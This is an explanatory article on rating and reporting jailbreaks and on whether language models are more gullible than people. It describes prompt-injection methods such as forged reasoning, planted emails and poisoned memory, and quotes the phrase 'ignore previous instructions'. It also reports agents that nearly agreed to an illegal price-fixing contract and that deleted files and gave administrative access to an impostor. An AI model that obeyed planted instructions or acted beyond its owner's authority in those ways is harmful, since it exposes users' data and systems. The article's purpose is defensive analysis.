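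Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high, because the attacker would have known a way into many systems before their owners could repair them. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

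By this reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would probably get level 0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct. The government could argue for a different level because the technique might also have exposed flaws that other models can't find. The score depends on who chooses the comparison and how many tasks they test.

Measuring gain against other available models also has the awkward effect that one company's weak safeguards can lower the rated severity of another company's failures. If attackers can already get help from a poorly protected model, a jailbreak of an equally capable but better protected model counts as less serious. This is still reasonable as a measure of added risk.

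CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic published the scale. They overlap with Anthropic's, but Anthropic's draft has no separate score for depth, which is whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task by an agent. Depth could matter in cybersecurity, where a real attack may take many steps and a jailbreak that works for only one answer leaves most of them to the attacker. CNAS also wants government agencies to reproduce reported jailbreaks and assess their severity, so that the judgement doesn't rest with the developer.

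### Reporting a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the severity scale but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own products. Companies like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Companies also apply different standards. Gleave says one treated a universal jailbreak as a top priority, while another, shown the same kind of output, replied that the problem was not on its roadmap.

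Researchers may also struggle to report what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but accepted participants must sign agreements not to discuss their findings without permission. Anthropic's agreement covers even problems it has fixed. If a jailbreak also works on other companies' models, it isn't clear whether the person who found it may tell those companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

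After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a more transparent programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for submissions and covers only cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the government's pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about cybersecurity than about biological weapons.

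They propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, warn every affected company and the government, and allow publication after a fixed period. Conventional software has had a similar service since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began passing reports of flaws to the companies concerned. But a software company can often repair a flaw completely, whereas a new classifier may stop one version of a jailbreak and miss the next. Publishing the details of a jailbreak could therefore remain risky long after the developer has announced a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms while keeping the full prompts and harmful answers confidential.

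## The 2026 debate over whether models are more gullible than people

In January 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan argued that current language models are far more gullible than people. OpenAI, by contrast, treats attacks on agents as a version of the fraud that people already face. The precautions that banks and shops take with their staff should also protect agents if agents and people have the same weakness, but may fail in unexpected places if the weakness is different in kind.

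### The worker at the drive-through

The essay, published on Schneier on Security, begins with a drive-through customer who orders a burger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would do it, but Schneier and Raghavan say a language model in the same job might.

The essay describes three layers of human defence. Instinct and cultural habit let people judge motive and risk from very little information, and make them careful when a mistake would be costly or irreversible. Social learning adds a memory of who has helped and who has cheated. Institutions add procedures, approvals and a boss to ask. People also have what the essay calls an interruption reflex, which makes them stop and think again when something feels wrong.

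According to Schneier and Raghavan, models reduce context to similarity between pieces of text. A chatbot asked whether a restaurant worker should give a customer all the money will say no. But the same model, working at the restaurant's order window, cannot reliably tell whether it is really taking orders or working through a hypothetical scenario. When unsure, a model tends to decide for itself instead of asking the boss, as a worker would. Training also rewards pleasing the user and concentrates on typical cases, although security depends on rare ones.

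Some of these faults are easier to fix than others. Schneier and Raghavan call overconfidence and eagerness to please training choices, which developers could make differently. They call the missing reflex an engineering deficiency. They consider resistance to prompt injection an unsolved scientific problem, because trusted commands and untrusted text pass through the same channel. The essay calls this problem unsolvable in one place, but elsewhere it makes the more defensible claim that nobody knows whether an immune model is possible.

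The essay's comparison of models with people rests on anecdotes. It says that flattery, appeals to the group and false urgency work on models although they wouldn't fool a third-grader. Such tactics did raise compliance in *Call Me A Jerk*, but that experiment had no human participants, and in the 2024 scam scenarios urgency didn't make any model more likely to accept an offer. When people and agents faced the same web pages, *DECEPTICON* found a large gap between them and *SusBench* found almost none.

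### Text that no person would obey

Attacks that involve no persuasion are better evidence for a difference in kind between models and people. The suffixes that GCG finds are often gibberish, and a person would not reveal a secret after hearing twenty random syllables. Schneier and Raghavan made this point in an earlier essay, *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025), which groups such strings with the stickers that fool image classifiers.

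The contrast between models and people is real, but researchers find adversarial strings using gradients or thousands of queries, and nobody can search a human brain that way. The failure to find a human equivalent is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that none exists. The closest attempts on people used faint changes to images and a program that learned to steer their choices, and these had real but much milder effects.

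Models' confusion about who is speaking is harder to dismiss. Ye and colleagues gave six OpenAI models harmful requests accompanied by text that imitated the model's own reasoning. The models answered about 60% of these requests, compared with at most 4% for plain requests and standard jailbreaks. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. But when the researchers kept the argument and removed the imitated style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models apparently treated the planted text as conclusions they had already reached, and so did not examine it.

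To look for the cause inside the models, Ye and colleagues took passages of ordinary web text and put each one between the markers for each role in turn, such as user, tool and the model's own reasoning. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the markers around a passage from the model's activations. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then tested it on text written in the style of a user but marked as coming from a tool. In four open models, style outweighed the marker, and the probe gave this text a 76 to 88% probability of being the user's.

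The same measurement predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, only the presentation of the planted command varied. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command looked least like the user's, according to the probe, and 70% of the time when it looked most like the user's. The probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

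People are partly vulnerable to this too. An accountant who pays a false invoice may have judged the sender by the tone of the email. But people don't usually mistake a stranger's words for their own thoughts. On their project page, Ye and colleagues point out that thoughts and speech reach a person through separate channels, whereas a model receives its own reasoning in the same string of text as everything else.

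### People in the same position

Schneier and Raghavan concede that people are fooled all the time, and two of their examples weaken the contrast they draw between people and models. The telephone hoaxes fooled fast-food restaurant workers who had the defences the essay describes. The "big store" con defeated people's judgement of context by presenting them with a false context. The essay's claim that most people can usually detect a scam also fits poorly with the laboratory results on spotting lies.

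The robber at the drive-through is also unskilled at deception, so comparing his chances with those of a skilled prompt injection reflects the attackers' skill as much as the targets' gullibility. Attackers have become more skilled, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Early injections were bare commands planted in a page, but the most effective ones now resemble the social engineering used on office staff. Outside researchers reported one in 2025 that looked like an email from a colleague following up on a meeting, and it worked in half of the tests with one particular request from the user. A filter that reads such an email has the same problem as a person trying to spot a lie, often with less context. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human employee would, but gives no measurements to support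 this.

In *AI Security Issues Are Social Engineering Issues*, hiblick (2026), a former employee of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, goes further and argues that people are a kind of system that has always let outsiders slip in false instructions.

OpenAI has said that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025), a comparison that is convenient for a company that sells agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that scams exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits the model's architecture. It argues that equating the two shifts responsibility away from the developer, because users can learn to recognise scams but only the developer can repair the model.

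The objection is right about responsibility, but training people is less effective than it implies. Training barely helped in the hospital phishing trial, and developers have had more success training models to resist manipulation.

### Better models or better guards

By the middle of 2026, simple tricks seldom worked on the best-defended systems. Fernando Irarrázaval, a programmer, invited the public to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a few lines of instructions listing things it must never do in response to an email. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and all of them failed. He credits the training that developers now give their models, but warns that a more sophisticated attack might still succeed.

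Other tests of the same model support his caution. Opus 4.6 without added safeguards also resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. But when it operated a graphical interface, also without them, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. How resistant a model appears can depend on the task and the attacker's skill.

It also matters whether the resistance comes from the model or from the classifiers and other checks around it. When Claude Opus 4.8 controlled a browser, most of the final protection came from the checks. VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without them and 0.5% with them. The models themselves had also been improving. Without the checks, the rate was 50.7% for the earlier and smaller Sonnet 4.6, and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, a stronger model with restricted access. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based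 prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

The checks around a model do more than the model itself to block jailbreaks on dangerous subjects. Fable and Mythos still share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Resisting a stranger's instructions and refusing a harmful request from the user also seem to be separate abilities. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every reported test of prompt injection. But when tested as an agent without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared.

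Schneier and Raghavan compare a supported worker with a largely unsupported model. They count an employer's procedures and approvals among the restaurant worker's defences, which makes it hard to dismiss a model's classifiers as cheating. A fair comparison would set either a bare model against a person alone, or a protected product against an employee with a manager and a rulebook.

Ye and colleagues doubt that better scores mean better understanding, and they argue that relying on resemblance to known attacks has a drawback even when it works. A model that treats every request to upload a file as suspicious will also be suspicious when its owner asks. If it could reliably tell who was speaking, it could ignore strangers and still obey its owner. The newest models they tested were from the GPT-5 family, so their experiments can't show how Opus 5 achieves its results.

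By July, Schneier's position had become more mixed. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, he still held that prompt injection can't be prevented in general, but added that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases (Schneier, 2026).

### Three hundred tries and ten thousand copies

A model may be easier to exploit than a person even if it resists each attempt equally well, because an attacker can repeat the attempt. A model without stored memory starts afresh each time, whereas hardly anyone would listen to the same false story hundreds of times. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that 300 tries all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

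A fraudster therefore tries the story on many people. If 10,000 people each have a 1% chance of falling for it, about 100 will. With 10,000 copies of a model, the result depends on what the 1% refers to. It may mean that a given text works on one run in a hundred, because the model picks words partly at random. The text then also deceives about 100 copies. Or it may mean that one text in a hundred works, but works on nearly every run, so that text would deceive nearly all 10,000 copies.

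| Attack | Average number deceived | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One story told to 10,000 people, each with a 1% chance of believing it | 100 | Between about 80 and 120 |
| One untested text sent to 10,000 copies, when one text in 100 works reliably | about 100 | 99% chance of almost none, 1% chance of nearly all |
| A text that the attacker has already found to work reliably | nearly 10,000 | Nearly all |

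The averages in the top two rows are the same, but someone attacking a model can move to the bottom row by testing texts on his own account before sending one that works to other people's agents. He needs to test about 100 on average to find it. A fraudster can rehearse too, but success with one person is much weaker evidence that the same approach will work on the next.

The 95% figure assumes that the tries are independent, and published tests show that they aren't. The table below compares measured success rates with those the one-try rate would imply if tries were independent. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier. The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

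| Model | Success on one try | Number of tries | Expected if tries were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

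Every measured rate is below the prediction, probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and never succeed in others, however often the attacker tries. Even so, repetition raised the attack's success rate on Opus 4.5 from one in twenty to more than half. An attacker who learns from each failure could exceed the predicted rate, while an operator who bans accounts could reduce the attacker's success.

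People's responses to a fraud aren't independent either. Someone who recognises it may warn relatives or report it, and the bank may then block the account before the next victim pays. Trust can also spread through a family or a church, so that one victim recruits others. These links change how widely the number of victims varies, but the average stays at 100 as long as each person's chance really is 1%, because averages add up whether or not events are independent. A fraud that spreads through groups may catch nobody in one town and forty people in the next.

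Operators give copies of the same model different instructions and tools, and some run older versions, so an attack that works on one assistant can fail on another. The similarity between copies also helps defenders. When a developer trains a model against a new attack, every customer can get the improvement by installing the new version, while people have to learn about a new fraud one by one.

### Human safeguards given to agents

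Of the three layers in the drive-through essay, institutions are the easiest to copy. Some products already have escalation, in which the agent stops and refers a doubtful decision to someone else. OpenAI's automated tester discovered an attack in which a planted email told a browser agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter. The user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. The Decoder reports that after a security update the agent noticed the planted instruction and asked the user what to do. OpenAI also describes a check that looks for cases where information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

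These examples show that developers can build something like an interruption reflex, but they don't show how often it works. Its value also depends on the person the model asks for help. When OpenAI's Operator asked its human supervisors for help with dark patterns, the supervisors avoided them only about half the time.

Second approval has been tested for longer, in a small shop that a Claude-based agent called Claudius ran in Anthropic's office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the company added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it denied, and refunds tripled. The two agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that US law has banned such deals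 since 1958.

Anthropic attributes some of this to the agents sharing one underlying model and therefore the same blind spots. Companies require two signatures so that the second person can catch what the first missed, and a near-identical colleague is less likely to do that. When Anthropic handed the shop to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, journalists staged a successful boardroom coup against the chief executive, according to the newspaper's account in To Vima.

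A simple procedure worked better. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a customer, and counts this among the most effective changes. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. The company also changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, so the trial can't isolate the procedure's effect.

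An agent that detects an impostor in one conversation can fail to recognise the same impostor in another. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested an agent with an impostor who had adopted its owner's display name. In the original channel, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong and refused to cooperate, but in a new private channel it accepted the same false identity and complied with requests to delete files and hand over administrative access. A shop assistant who had just turned away a fraudster would probably recognise him if he came back through another door. The researchers suggest storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions, which would help on that platform but not on services without stable IDs.

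When an agent has a lasting memory, an attacker can plant false entries in it, as *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) demonstrates. People also acquire false beliefs about whom to trust, but an agent may reload a planted entry word for word in every later session.

The remaining safeguard is to limit what a deceived agent or employee can do. A customer service worker may be able to refund a late delivery without having access to the company's bank account, and OpenAI recommends asking what controls a person in the agent's position would have. hiblick compares this to a valet key, which starts the car but won't open the boot. Such a limit doesn't require the agent to recognise the deception, so it should work equally well against gibberish, forged reasoning and a sad story. The evidence for it is mostly the logic of the design, and it makes the agent less useful. Schneier and Raghavan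 would have the drive-through agent understand food orders and pass everything else to a manager. That is safe for a burger restaurant, but it defeats much of the purpose of an assistant meant to read email, book travel and pay bills.
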